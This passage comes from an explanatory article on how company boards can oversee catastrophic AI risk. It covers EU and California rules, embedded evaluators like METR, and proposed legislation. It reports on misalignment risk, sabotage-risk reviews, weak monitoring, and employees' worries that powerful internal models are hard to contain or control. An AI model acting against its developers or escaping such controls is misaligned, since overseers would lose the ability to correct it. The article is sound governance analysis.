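Regulators have begun to require some of the reporting that these boards lack. Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs must decide and document who is responsible for checking its management of systemic risks, meaning very large risks to society. The company can assign the checking to employees or outsiders, but the results must go to its board or an equivalent body.

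Most of the rules in SB 53, California's frontier AI law, apply to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must describe the internal governance that ensures they follow their published safety frameworks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

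SB 53 also gives directors information that does not depend on what the chief executive tells them. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously and share these reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a director or an officer of wrongdoing, the company does not have to share it with that person.

Neither set of rules specifies when a board should stop a model. California's penalties are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation, compared with the $2 billion a year that the hypothetical developer would save by going without its safety measure. The laws may matter more because they lead to directors receiving written warnings, which could support a Caremark claim.

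### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could give a board a second opinion, but until recently they saw little of the evidence. According to Gomez and colleagues, when the non-profit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks in 2025, it relied mostly on the company's answers to detailed assumptions instead of inspecting the sensitive evidence.

METR's access has since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo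 Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

METR's review of another Anthropic risk report, published on 20 October 2026, shows what a board can gain from outside review. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

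METR's explanation matters to the board because a safety argument that depends on a model's limits no longer holds once the company trains a more capable model. The board should ask what will replace that argument, and whether the replacement will be ready before the next model is. A director who heard only that the risk was low might reasonably move to the next item without asking.

The review also shows that redactions can hide important evidence. METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that the company withheld from the public version. In November, METR separately assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and reported that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. That is a real danger, but readers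 then have to take the conclusions largely on trust. Directors can avoid this problem by insisting on the full version, preferably from the evaluators themselves.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In their own tests, both companies had found it hard to contain or control models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

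OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Neither reply is a denial, but the report does not establish how many employees hold these views or whether those closest to the tests are more worried than the rest.

Anthropic's point about internal use shows a gap in the boards' powers. OpenAI's committee has explicit power to halt a release, but this does not cover a model that the company keeps for its own researchers. The committee can also require changes to safety procedures, which may let it restrict internal use, but this is less clear than an explicit right to block it. To control the risk, a board would need to approve large training runs before they start, and new models before their first internal use as well as before their sale.

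### Can boards do this at all?

Advocates of better internal governance do not claim that it is enough. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient. The argument for starting with internal governance is that a company can improve it immediately, without waiting for legislation, and that only insiders can see a problem early. Anthropic's board, for instance, could decide at its next meeting to require a vote of the directors before any model above a stated level of capability goes into use.

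However thorough the audits, the invented developer's directors could understand the risk perfectly and still find that the safety measure costs the company more than it saves. Even directors who put the public first might decide that waiting would achieve nothing if other companies didn't wait too, because a less careful rival would take the lead. These are the usual reasons for regulating an industry that harms outsiders.

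In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed his earlier call for a slowdown in September.

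A rapid internal audit takes six to eight weeks, so directors could have its results before the waiting period ended. If the law also bound competitors, directors could take time to read the results without falling behind them. But the law would not bind developers in other countries. Gomez and colleagues cite evidence that the US and Chinese governments both expect to manage the risks of AI after they appear rather than restrain its development beforehand.

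David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control, according to Axios. The concern is reasonable, since a trillion-dollar developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a start-up can, and established companies in many industries have supported rules that kept out new ones. The concern applies less to the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company has the strongest model.

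Safety advocates have nearly the opposite complaint. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and The Next Web reported that they considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that the company called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

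A company can seek rules that burden its smaller rivals too much and protect the public too little, so both complaints could be right. Lawmakers can address the burden on rivals by exempting small developers, as SB 53 largely does, and the risk to the public by letting someone other than the developers set the standard for blocking a model. Directors would still need to oversee risks under such a law, because a regulator has to know about a danger before it can block a training run, and the earliest signs are likely to appear inside the company.
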